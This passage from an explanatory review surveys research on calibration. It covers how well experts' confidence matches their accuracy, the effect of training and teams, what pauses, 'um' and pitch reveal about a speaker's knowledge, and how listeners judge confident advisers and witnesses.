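Results this good could be due to easy topics, and a follow-up study looked for signs of this. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words such as "likely" that the researchers could translate into numbers. Those 2,013 were also well calibrated, apart from some underconfidence. The forecasts that the reports highlighted as key judgments were as good as the rest, so the analysts' record did not depend on trivial predictions.

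### Professionals with worse records

In 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead studied doctors who estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 outpatients with a cough, before X-rays showed who had it. Of the patients given a chance of nearly 90 percent, no more than about one in five had pneumonia. The doctors' estimates were far too high, but they were still diagnostic, because pneumonia was rare in these patients and those in the top group were far more likely than the others to have it.

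In a 2013 study, Meyer and colleagues gave 118 doctors four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors diagnosed 55 percent of the easier cases correctly but only 6 percent of the harder ones. Their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. If we read those scores as percentages, the doctors were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 on the harder ones. The 58 points don't describe ordinary practice, because the study used just four cases, chosen partly for their difficulty. But the doctors evidently didn't notice how much less likely they were to solve the harder cases.

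In a 1962 experiment by Oskamp, which Lichtenstein and colleagues review, 21 experienced clinical psychologists, 23 trainees and 28 undergraduates used 200 personality test profiles to judge whether each man had entered hospital for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were generally overconfident.

Experience doesn't seem to make lawyers much better at judging their chances. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they wanted from a case headed for trial, and to state their chance of getting it. In 44 percent of the cases, the result was worse than the minimum. The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fall short didn't improve their calibration either.

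For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. About 15 percent of the things they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the things they called certain did not. Tetlock distinguished "foxes", who consider a problem from several perspectives, from "hedgehogs", who stay within one specialty, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*. The foxes did better, but Mandel and Barnes note that even the best foxes' forecasts accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76 percent for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. The more sophisticated statistical models that Tetlock tested did much better than the foxes.

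Economists have a longer public record than most of these groups. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected their predictions about the American economy every quarter since 1968. Campbell and Moore found in 2024 that the forecasters were on average 53 percent confident that they were right, but were right 23 percent of the time. Part of this gap may come from the format. Forecasters state how likely each of several ranges is, and random inconsistency makes people miss ranges more often, as with the judge guessing dates in the quiz section. But it seems unlikely that inconsistency alone would cut the hit rate to less than half the stated confidence.

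People who run clinical trials predict their own success, and their predictions are the worst of all. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares forecasts with results:

| Outcome of the trial | Average forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached its main scientific goal | 59.6% | 43.3% |
| Recruited as many patients as planned | 78.8% | 42.7% |
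| Closed on time | 72.2% | 13.4% |

When investigators forecast trial closing dates, their Brier score was 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 percent. They were moderately good at telling which trials would reach their main goal, with a discrimination score of 77 percent. An investigator's optimism therefore gives some indication of which trials are more likely to succeed, but it is a poor estimate of a trial's actual chance of success.

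Cancer researchers were also too hopeful about other people's work. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts estimated the chance that repeating a laboratory study would again give a statistically significant result. None of the five repeats did, but only 20 percent of the forecasts that leaned either way leaned towards failure. The sample included hundreds of forecasts but just five outcomes, so it is much weaker evidence about cancer researchers in general than the number of forecasts suggests.

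### Regular environments and fast feedback

Weather forecasters are much better calibrated than lawyers, and the difference may lie in their tasks. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau proposed that experts do well when they judge stable things and learn the outcomes, and badly when they judge human behavior without much feedback. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with good feedback.

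This theory is about experts' accuracy, which is different from their calibration. An expert can't discriminate well in an irregular environment, but she can still be calibrated if she states modest probabilities. She will be overconfident only if she also doesn't know how irregular the environment is, and feedback could teach her that. Irregularity should therefore mainly reduce discrimination, while poor feedback should mainly reduce calibration.

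According to Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, someone who knows how all her earlier forecasts turned out should always expect to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, she should expect it only if she regards the events as independent of each other. Suppose an economist gives a 90 percent chance to each of ten forecasts that will all come true if there is no recession and all fail if there is one. Her record will show ten successes or none, never nine, even if 90 percent was the right number. The result describes what a consistent person should expect, so it doesn't show that real people will learn from feedback.

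The table compares the theory with the track records. The second column is rough because a field's regularity is a matter of judgment.

| Professionals | Regular environment? | Fast, clear feedback? | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Largely | Yes, within a day or so | Good |
| Expert bridge players | Yes | Yes, within minutes | Good |
| Intelligence analysts | No | No | Good, but underconfident |
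| Doctors judging pneumonia | Largely | Only for some patients | Poor |
| Trial lawyers | Partly | Clear but slow | Poor |
| Political experts | No | Slow and often vague | Poor |
| Economists | Partly | Clear, within months | Poor |

Weather forecasters, bridge players, lawyers and political experts fit the idea that confidence predicts accuracy best when cases follow regular patterns and feedback is quick. Doctors fit less well, because pneumonia has regular symptoms and an X-ray gives an answer the same day, so their confidence should predict accuracy better than it does. In ordinary practice, though, a doctor X-rays the patients she is worried about and sends the others home, so she rarely finds out about those who had pneumonia without looking ill. Treatment also makes it harder to tell whether a forecast was right. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors are unlikely to question a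 forecast if the patient recovers, and lawyers are unlikely to question theirs if the client does well.

Economists are a clearer exception to the idea that feedback improves calibration. They can see from official statistics within months how far off they were, yet they remained very overconfident over decades. Either feedback doesn't teach calibration when the environment keeps changing, or forecasters don't use it to check their probabilities. The early weather records suggest the second. The forecasters in Salt Lake City saw every day whether it had rained, but still overstated the chance of rain. To correct this, they needed to know how often it rained across all the days when they said "60 percent".

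The intelligence analysts are the most serious exception to this pattern. They predicted wars and elections and, according to Mandel and Barnes, had no systematic feedback on their forecasts, yet they were better calibrated than Tetlock's experts, who forecast similar subjects. Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the experts who perform badly.

Mandel and Barnes attribute the result to accountability. Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyze their forecasts anonymously. The analysts had to defend theirs to managers, who had the final say, and to skeptical readers in government, and they knew the consequences of being wrong on an important issue. This would explain why the analysts were most cautious about hard and important questions. Other experts also usually commented on their drafts, so a forecast was the work of several people.

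Accountability can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers are accountable to their clients and are still overconfident. Which mistakes people get blamed for may matter more. Forecasters get more complaints about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine, and the early forecasters overstated the chance of rain. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and the doctors overstated the chance of pneumonia. A lawyer who sounds doubtful may lose a client, while an analyst who overstates a threat may embarrass a government. This explanation fits the direction of each group's errors, but none of the studies varied the blame to test it.

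A 2025 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman supports the idea that the analysts were well calibrated because of how their office worked, not because of their profession. It covered more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They answered a researcher's questions alone, whereas the Canadian analysts chose their own predictions and had managers who could send a prediction back.

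### Training, teams and scoring

If many professionals lack feedback on their probability estimates, providing it should improve their calibration. In a 1958 experiment, Adams and Adams had 14 people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration curves after each of five sessions. By the fifth day, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy had fallen by 48 percent. In a comparison group of six people who saw no calibration results, the gap grew by 36 percent.

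Oskamp compared two ways of narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy, with the undergraduates who had judged the personality tests. He taught some of them simple rules for reading the profiles, and their accuracy rose from 67 to 73 percent while their confidence stayed at 78. The others saw their calibration results and discussed how to improve them, and their confidence fell from 78 to 74 percent while their accuracy stayed at 68. Overconfidence roughly halved in both groups.

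Calibration training improves people's performance quickly, but the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 training sessions, and almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The training helped modestly with several related tasks and not at all with two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

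Forecasting tournaments later tested how training affects forecasts of real events. In the 2010s, a research agency of the American intelligence community ran a competition between university groups. A University of Pennsylvania team called the Good Judgment Project won by a wide margin each year. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) covers 743 of the project's participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Their scores depended partly on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and partly on whether they had training and worked in teams.

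The training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened in the past, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Teams shared information and argued about their reasons. The project put its most accurate 2 percent of forecasters together in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters each improved both calibration and discrimination. Teams did about 10 percent better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. In a later analysis by Chang and colleagues, training that took less than an hour improved scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years.

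These percentages refer to the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination. A 10 percent improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18. It doesn't mean that stated probabilities moved 10 points closer to the truth. Friedman found that even two minutes of training substantially reduced overconfidence among the NATO officials, which fits Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that most of the gain from training comes early. People seem to learn quickly that they are too sure of themselves, but they take longer to learn which answers to doubt.

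Averaging many people's forecasts can also produce good calibration. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports miscalibration scores for a crowd's forecasts of 0.0043 with bins 1 point wide and 0.0015 with bins 5 points wide. The square roots give typical gaps of 6.6 and 3.9 points between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Both scores describe the same forecasts, so scores for different groups are comparable only if they use the same bins.

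An organization can also correct its forecasts after people have made them, if it knows their usual error. Mandel and Barnes made the analysts' probabilities more extreme by raising the odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^2.2

A forecast of 75 percent has odds of 3 to 1, and raising 3 to the power of 2.2 gives odds of about 11 to 1, or 92 percent. Correcting every forecast this way cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 points to 4.2. Rounding the corrected forecasts to the nearest step on the analysts' own scale gave a gap of 4.6 points. But Mandel and Barnes chose the power that worked best on the same forecasts they used to test it, and they warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. The correction would make an overconfident agency's forecasts worse. Readers who have learned that "75 percent" from this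 office means 90 would also correct the new forecasts a second time unless someone told them about the change.

### Selection in track records

Unlike quizzes, track records show how people's real judgments turned out, including ones that mattered to them. In some fields they are also large. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) draws on almost 13 million rain forecasts from two years. Most professions leave no such archive, and researchers can score only precisely stated judgments that can be checked later.

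Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 intelligence judgments, of which 2,315 were predictions without an "if" attached. The analysts had given numbers to 1,943 of these, and the outcome was clear for 1,562. A few more exclusions left the 1,514 they scored. The excluded forecasts include the vaguest ones, so the analysts could look more accurate than they were. To test this, Mandel and Barnes treated forecasts with words like "could" or "might" as 50 percent, and the Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.097. In a separate test, they gave partial credit for unclear outcomes, and it worsened to 0.090. Both scores are still far better than the 0.240 that predicting the base rate every time would give.

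That test can't account for the analysts' choice of questions. Tetlock's experts and the doctors in Meyer's study had to answer the questions they were given. An analyst who has no idea how an election will turn out can write about something else, so comparing her record with those of Tetlock's experts overstates the difference in skill. Selection may bias lawyers' records in the opposite direction. Many disputes settle before anyone sets a trial date, and those that remain may include unusually many where a lawyer was too optimistic to settle. If so, the record exaggerates how overconfident lawyers are across all their cases.

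Choosing forecasters by past success can also mislead. If 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips, about 11 will get at least nine right by luck. A tournament that picks its best forecasters after one year will therefore pick some who were just lucky. The Good Judgment Project could check for luck because it followed the same people over time, and Mellers and colleagues report that their skill was surprisingly consistent. Its participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so their results are a baseline for able, interested volunteers.

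Finally, the analysts' numbers never reached the people who used their reports. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviews about a decade of this Canadian research and finds that the forecasts were accurate whether or not the analysts had written a number. The researchers got that result by converting the words into numbers as the analysts meant them. When they instead assumed that readers would interpret phrases such as "likely" for themselves, the forecasts were substantially less accurate.

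## Hedges, hesitations and pauses in recorded speech

The Canadian analysts chose words like "likely" deliberately and could change them before anyone read the report. Someone who answers a question aloud can also show doubt without meaning to, for example by pausing before the answer, saying "um" or ending on a rising pitch. Since the 1990s, psychologists have recorded such answers to find out how much these signs reveal about what the speaker knows.

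### The feeling of knowing

A person who can't recall a name may still feel sure that she would know it if she heard it. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) defines this feeling of knowing as a prediction about how well she will later do on something she has failed to recall. Researchers usually test the prediction with a recognition task. For example, someone who can't say which sport awards the Stanley Cup later picks an answer from a list of four sports. If she picks ice hockey, her memory probably held something she couldn't produce when asked.

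Guessing inflates the score on such a test. If she remembers a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, she will get k + (1 − k) ÷ 4 of them right on average, so a score of 55 percent corresponds to knowing only 40 percent.

Researchers disagree about where the feeling of knowing comes from. Koriat (1995), in *Our Knowledge of Our Own Knowledge*, describes the common view that people have a special mechanism for checking whether an answer is stored in memory. A rival view is that they infer this from clues, such as how familiar the question sounds or how much comes to mind when they try to answer. If the rival view is right, a familiar question can give someone a strong feeling of knowing an answer she never learned.

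Other people may be able to observe some of those clues. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had 106 people try to answer general-information questions, predict which of the answers they had missed they would be most likely to recognize, and then take a multiple-choice test. They were testing whether these predictions depend on private information or on behavior that an observer could also see.

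### Slow answers and slow non-answers

Smith and Clark (1993) asked people factual questions in a conversational setting and recorded their replies. The speakers then rated how likely they were to recognize the correct answer, and took a recognition test to check those ratings. When speakers had a weaker feeling of knowing, they took longer to begin their answers, hedged more, and said "um" and "uh" more often. Their answers were also more likely to end on a rising pitch.

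Speakers who took longer to say "I don't know" had a stronger feeling of knowing, the reverse of the pattern for answers.

Both results make sense if the delay shows how long someone kept searching. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia. Someone who knows it well says "Canberra" within a second. Someone who never learned it says "no idea" almost as quickly, because nothing comes to mind that is worth pursuing. Someone who half knows it takes longest, and after five seconds either says "Canberra?" or gives up. A long delay therefore suggests partial knowledge whether or not the person answers. For a listener, a long delay is a worse sign than a quick answer but a better one than a quick "no idea".

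In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) repeated Smith and Clark's experiment and then played the recorded replies to listeners, who judged how likely the speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came slowly or ended on a rising pitch, and higher ratings to non-answers that came slowly.

The slow replies might also have differed in other ways, so Brennan and Williams edited recordings to make the delay either one or five seconds. Listeners rated answers higher after the one-second delay and non-answers higher after the five-second delay. Compared with a silent delay, one containing an "um" or "uh" lowered the ratings of answers and raised those of non-answers. Listeners evidently took the same pause to mean different things depending on what followed it.

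A speaker's face can also show doubt. Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues filmed people responding to factual questions (*Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*; reported in full in Swerts and Krahmer, *Audiovisual prosody and feeling of knowing*, 2005). Speakers with a weak feeling of knowing departed from a neutral voice and expression more often than those with a strong one when they gave an answer, but less often when they gave none. People who judged the clips could tell strong from weak feelings of knowing by sound or picture alone, but they did better with both.

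These experiments mainly link hesitation to the speaker's feeling of knowing, which only imperfectly predicts what she knows. Suppose pause length correlates at −0.4 with the feeling of knowing, and the feeling correlates at 0.4 with passing the recognition test. If pause length is related to knowledge only through the feeling, its correlation with the test is −0.4 × 0.4, or −0.16. Pauses will predict the test better than this if they also reflect something about her knowledge that the speaker doesn't feel.

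### Separating knowledge from felt confidence

In 2021, Goupil and Aucouturier looked for signs of speakers' confidence and accuracy in prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and tempo of speech. They briefly flashed a word on a screen, then had people say aloud which of two words it had been and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Pitch and speaking rate were related mainly to the speakers' confidence, while loudness was related more to whether they were right. Software given only the prosody could tell right answers from wrong ones up to 60 percent of the time, not far above chance.

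Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, tested whether the same is true of memory. Forty students learned the English translations of 35 Lithuanian words. They saw each Lithuanian word, said the translation into a headset, and rated their certainty on a slider before learning whether they were right. The researchers analyzed 5,186 spoken answers. The table gives the correlations.

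| Feature of the spoken answer | Correlation with being right | Correlation with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer delay before speaking | −0.37 | −0.16 |
| Louder voice | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Pitch rising towards the end | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Faster speech | −0.11 | −0.18 |

As in the earlier experiment, loudness was related more to accuracy, while pitch and tempo were related more to confidence. A statistical model with this division fitted the data better than models in which all three reflected only memory or only confidence.

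Wilschut and colleagues unexpectedly found that students spoke more slowly when they were confident. In studies with longer utterances, confident people usually speak faster, partly because they pause less. The students gave single-word answers, as in Goupil and Aucouturier's experiment, which also found that confident people spoke more slowly.

All the correlations with prosody are weak. If loudness follows a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, a correlation of 0.12 means that a randomly chosen right answer is louder than a randomly chosen wrong one about 57 percent of the time. The equivalent figure is a little over 70 percent for the delay before speaking, and about the same for stated confidence, which had a correlation of 0.39 with being right. In this task, the delay predicted accuracy almost as well as the student's stated confidence did, but in the lineup experiments confidence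 was clearly the better predictor.

### Children's hesitations

West, Baer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Young Children Use Verbal Disfluency as a Cue to Their Own Confidence?*, studied 60 children aged five to eight. In each of 24 rounds, a child answered two questions of the same kind, such as what baby cats and baby swans are called, then picked the answer they were more sure of. Having to choose kept the children from saying they were very sure of everything, as young children tend to do. Of the answers they picked, 73 percent were right, compared with 33 percent of the others.

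| Average per answer | Right | Wrong | Picked and right | Not picked and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before speaking | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Share of speaking time spent on "um", "uh" and similar sounds | 3.2% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Share of speaking time spent on hedges | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Children hesitated and hedged more when they were wrong, and also when they were less sure. To separate accuracy from confidence, West and colleagues looked at answers where the two disagreed, because the child had picked a wrong answer or passed over a right one. There, hedges and "ums" had no reliable relation to the child's choice, and children took longer to begin the answers they picked than the ones they passed over, the opposite of what was expected. West and colleagues concluded that hesitation tracks accuracy, and tracks confidence only when the two agree.

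The conclusion is well supported for the delay before an answer starts. When confidence and accuracy disagree, the answers the child picked are all wrong and the ones the child passed over are all right. So if wrong answers start late regardless of the child's confidence in them, the picked answers will start later than the ones passed over.

The conclusion is less secure for hedges and "ums". Suppose children say "um" a little more when they are wrong and, separately, a little more when they are unsure. For a wrong answer the child feels sure of, or a right answer the child doubts, one influence raises the number of "ums" and the other lowers it. If the influences are equally strong, both kinds of answer will contain the same number of "ums", as West and colleagues found. Their result therefore fits a signal that tracks accuracy and confidence about equally.

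Part of the link with accuracy may also come from the scoring. "I don't know" counted as wrong, and the experimenter prompted silent children after 15 seconds to guess and after 30 to say they didn't know. Some of the slowest replies were therefore wrong by definition.

Hesitation isn't always linked to accuracy in adults. In *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people 40 general-knowledge questions each. Participants rated their feeling of knowing as soon as they saw the question, thought aloud while searching for the answer, and then rated their confidence in their answer. Disfluencies ("um", "uh" and similar interruptions) were unrelated to accuracy and to the feeling of knowing, but people who hesitated more were less confident afterwards.

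Thinking aloud may explain why this differs from the earlier results. Someone who talks throughout a search will say "um" many times, whether or not the search succeeds. In Smith and Clark's experiment, speakers rated their feeling of knowing after replying, when they could take their own hesitation into account.

Hand gestures were associated with higher confidence but not with higher accuracy, so they would not have helped a listener judge whether the speaker was right.

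### Effort in witnesses' accounts

Besides picking faces, witnesses describe what happened, and a single interview may produce dozens of statements that researchers can check against a film of the event. In 2018, Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza reported that signs of effort, such as delays and hedges, help predict whether a statement is correct.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019) repeated the test by interviewing people who had watched a film of a staged crime. Wrong statements contained more signs of effort than correct ones. Correct answers also began sooner, but pauses within an answer were a better guide to its accuracy than the time before it began. The witnesses were more confident when they were right, and the signs of effort explained part of this link. People may therefore judge their own memories partly by how hard they were to retrieve.

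An officer's written summary usually leaves out pauses and "ums", so only a recording preserves them. A story should also become easier to tell with practice, so a false detail that a witness has repeated to friends, police and lawyers may come out as smoothly as a true one. Pauses and "ums" are therefore probably most useful for judging accuracy in the first interview.

### Is "um" a word?

Linguists call "um" and "uh" filled pauses, and they disagree about whether people say them on purpose. Clark and Fox Tree (2002) distinguish three views, that "um" is a symptom of trouble, a signal that isn't part of language, or an ordinary word, and argue for the third. In their account, speakers use one set of signals to convey their message and another to comment on their own performance, including its delays and mistakes. Speakers use "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a longer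 one.

*Explaining the, uh, Pauses in Speech* (Stanford Magazine, 1999) reports that in large collections of transcribed speech, "uh" came before delays averaging 2.65 seconds and "um" before delays averaging 8.83 seconds. In ordinary conversation, someone else would normally have started talking within 8.83 seconds. When speakers pronounced "the" as "thee", a pause followed 81 percent of the time.

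Critics who analyzed recordings of Senator Hillary Clinton replied that in most cases no silence followed "um" or "uh", so these sounds could hardly announce a delay. Clark and Fox Tree answered in Language Log's *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um* that speakers announce the delay they expect, and can't know in advance how long it will last. This is reasonable, but it makes their claim harder to test, because a speaker who expected a delay that didn't happen sounds the same as one who never expected any.

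Language Log's *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* questions whether Clark and Fox Tree used the best data. They took their pause data from a British collection and described Switchboard, a 2.7-million-word collection of telephone conversations, as having no markings for pauses. But Switchboard was about 16 times the size of the British collection, and its original 1993 release gave the timing of every word.

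Corley and Stewart took the other side in a 2008 review of the research. They concluded that listeners are very sensitive to hesitations, but that there is little evidence speakers produce them intentionally or that "um" is a word in the usual sense. On this view, "um" is a by-product of difficulty in planning what to say. Listeners can learn from it even if the speaker doesn't mean to tell them anything, just as they can learn from a cough that someone is ill.

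People recognize a word faster when it follows an "um", possibly because they understand "um" as a warning. Corley and Hartsuiker (2011) tested this explanation in *Why Um Helps Auditory Word Recognition*. Participants heard instructions to press a button for one of two pictures, with a delay just before the picture's name in half of the trials. The delay helped by the same amount whether it contained an "um", silence or an artificial tone, so listeners may benefit from the extra time and not from any meaning of "um". Brennan and Williams's listeners also did not distinguish between "um" and "uh".

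In the Language Log post, callers to British answering machines produced 319 filled pauses in 5,000 words, or 64 per 1,000, while the American telephone conversations contained 79,623 in 2.7 million words, or 29 per 1,000. Nobody can interrupt a caller who is talking to a machine, so these callers had no need to say "um" to prevent interruption, which is often given as its purpose. The comparison is rough, because the countries, the people and perhaps the transcribers' habits differed. Wilschut and colleagues' students also changed their loudness and pitch while sitting alone at a computer. Some of these signs clearly arise when nobody is listening, though speakers can still use them deliberately in conversation.

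### Why by-products can be more honest

If Corley and Stewart are right that a pause is caused by the search for an answer, pauses would help listeners judge what a speaker knows. Anyone can say "definitely" without knowing the answer, but a speaker who hasn't found it can't shorten the search by wanting to look clever. She can avoid the pause only by guessing or saying something she prepared earlier.

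Smith and Clark pointed out that people who answer questions try both to give information and to make a good impression. The wish to make a good impression should affect hedges more than pauses, because it is easier to leave out "I think" than to remember faster. Hesitations can also reveal mistakes that the speaker doesn't notice. West and colleagues describe a study of Catalan-speaking preschoolers who said they were "very sure" of most of their answers, yet hesitated more on the ones they got wrong.

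People can still hide some hesitation. Suppose half of speakers' answers are right, and they give 70 of every 100 right answers quickly but only 30 of every 100 wrong ones. A quick answer is then right 70 percent of the time, and a slow one is wrong 70 percent of the time. If the speakers learn to hide half of their hesitations, whether they are right or wrong, 85 of every 100 right answers and 65 of every 100 wrong ones are quick. A quick answer is now right only 57 percent of the time (85 of 150), but a slow one is still wrong 70 percent of the time (35 of 50). Training people to speak fluently therefore weakens fluency as a sign of knowledge, but the remaining hesitations predict errors as well as before.

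Slow non-answers are easier to fake. A student who has no idea can wait five seconds, frown and say the answer is on the tip of her tongue. She loses nothing by doing this, and it makes her look better informed. The by-product argument therefore mainly supports trusting hesitation as a sign of doubt, and gives little reason to trust it as a sign of hidden knowledge.

### Other causes of hesitation

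People produce about six disfluencies per 100 words of English, and many aren't caused by doubt. Yılmaz and colleagues list rare words, words with several meanings and unfamiliar topics among the causes, and note that people tend to speak less fluently when they can't see their listener. Nerves can also make people hesitate. A frightened witness may hesitate over her own address, so a jury can infer less about her certainty from her hesitation over the robber's coat than it could if she were relaxed.

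People also differ in how much they hesitate. In West and colleagues' experiment, the number of "ums" and similar sounds per child ranged from 0 to 45, and two children made none but did hedge. An "um" means more from someone who rarely says it. Wilschut and colleagues allowed for this by measuring each student's loudness, pitch and tempo against that student's own average. A listener who hears a stranger answer one question can't make that comparison, so the weak correlations in the first table probably overstate how much that listener can learn from the voice.

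Second-language speakers often pause to find a word even when they know the fact. Most of the students in Wilschut and colleagues' study were Dutch or German and answered in English, and the researchers recommend repeating the experiment with native speakers. They also suspect that the students spoke unusually clearly because a computer was transcribing them.

A rising pitch is ambiguous even among native speakers of English, some of whom end ordinary statements on a rise to be polite or to check that the listener is following. In tonal languages, pitch also distinguishes one word from another. In *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels* (Ji, Hu and Jiang, 2022), four speakers of a Chinese dialect with eight tones said words as if certain, as if they had a 50 percent chance of being right, and neutrally. Compared with the neutral version, they raised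 their pitch to sound unsure and their volume to sound confident. They changed their average pitch and loudness more on words with a flat tone than on words whose tone falls and rises.

These speakers were acting, so the recordings show how people think doubt should sound, which may differ from how it sounds when they feel it. Listeners' expectations may differ from both. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier studies people often raised their pitch when they tried to sound confident, while listeners heard lower-pitched voices as confident.

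## Experiments on how listeners judge confident speakers and models

Confidence can help listeners only if they interpret it correctly, and they often cannot check whether they have. Psychologists usually study this by inventing a speaker, such as a financial adviser or a trial witness, and varying how sure the speaker sounds while keeping the facts the same. Researchers have recently begun to do the same with text from language models.

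### Preference for the more confident adviser

Price et al. (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24, but the overconfident one stated his confidence 15 points higher, for example 80 percent when the other said 65.

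In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. An early press release, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reported that two thirds of them would rather hire him. They also thought he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence made them think he had been right more often. Price and Stone proposed that people use a "confidence heuristic", a shortcut of assuming that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

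The students had a partial excuse. Suppose both advisers are right on the same 18 of 24 stocks, and the moderate one says 75 percent every time while the overconfident one says 90. Someone comparing them stock by stock will see that the overconfident adviser was closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further from it on 6. But the moderate adviser has the better Brier score, which penalizes large misses heavily, at 0.19 against 0.21 (lower is better). Few people would notice such a small difference without keeping a running total.

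Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This makes sense, since a forecaster who is 95 percent sure about next year's share prices may seem not to understand the stock market. The effect disappears when the situation is highly certain.

### Confident witnesses

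Juries face a similar choice when they decide whether to believe a witness. In 1988, Cutler, Penrod and Stuve showed students a videotaped robbery trial that depended on an eyewitness. They varied ten features of the case, including whether the robber wore a disguise and whether the witness was 80 or 100 percent confident. The witness's confidence affected the verdicts, but the features that make memory better or worse had little effect.

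Students may not judge witnesses as jurors do, and Garrett, Liu and colleagues (2020) have since studied how a witness's confidence affects prospective jurors. The larger problem is that jurors hear how confident the witness is at trial, and encouragement may have raised that confidence by then.

### A voice that sounds certain and honest

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used software to randomly vary the pitch, loudness and duration of recorded nonsense words. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these recordings in each of two sessions a week apart. They picked the voice in each pair that sounded more certain in one session and more dishonest in the other. The researchers then compared the chosen voices with the rejected ones to work out which features influenced the listeners' judgments.

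Listeners judged certainty and honesty from nearly the same features. Speakers sounded certain and honest if their pitch fell towards the end, their syllables started loudly and they spoke fast. Speakers with the opposite features sounded doubtful or deceitful. Listeners' judgments of the same pair matched across the two sessions 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That is fairly high, since listeners who heard the same pair twice in one session gave the same answer only 66 to 70 percent of the time.

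An honest speaker searching for a word may therefore sound like a liar. Listeners may also be wrong about what certainty sounds like. Words spoken faster sounded more certain to them, but the students who translated Lithuanian words spoke more slowly when they were sure.

Context changed judgments of honesty but not of certainty. In a second experiment, Goupil and colleagues told one group of listeners that the speakers had been answering questions of varying difficulty, and another that the speakers had been playing poker and might be bluffing. The first group thought the expected voices sounded certain. Listeners in the poker group disagreed about which speakers were lying, perhaps because some suspected that a good bluffer would try to sound sure.

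### When the confident speaker turns out to be wrong

Sounding sure is risky for a speaker if listeners later learn that the claim was false. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments on how listeners react. Jarrett (2007) describes them for the British Psychological Society in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted some doubt. In half the versions, the witness also got a detail wrong, saying that a thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he had.

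Students found a sure witness more credible than a doubtful one when neither made a mistake, but less credible when both made the same one. A doubtful witness who made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who made none.

In the second experiment, 103 people read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident and an uncertain witness, and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain one more credible. The mistakes were unrelated to the accident, but they showed that the confident witness could be wrong even when sure.

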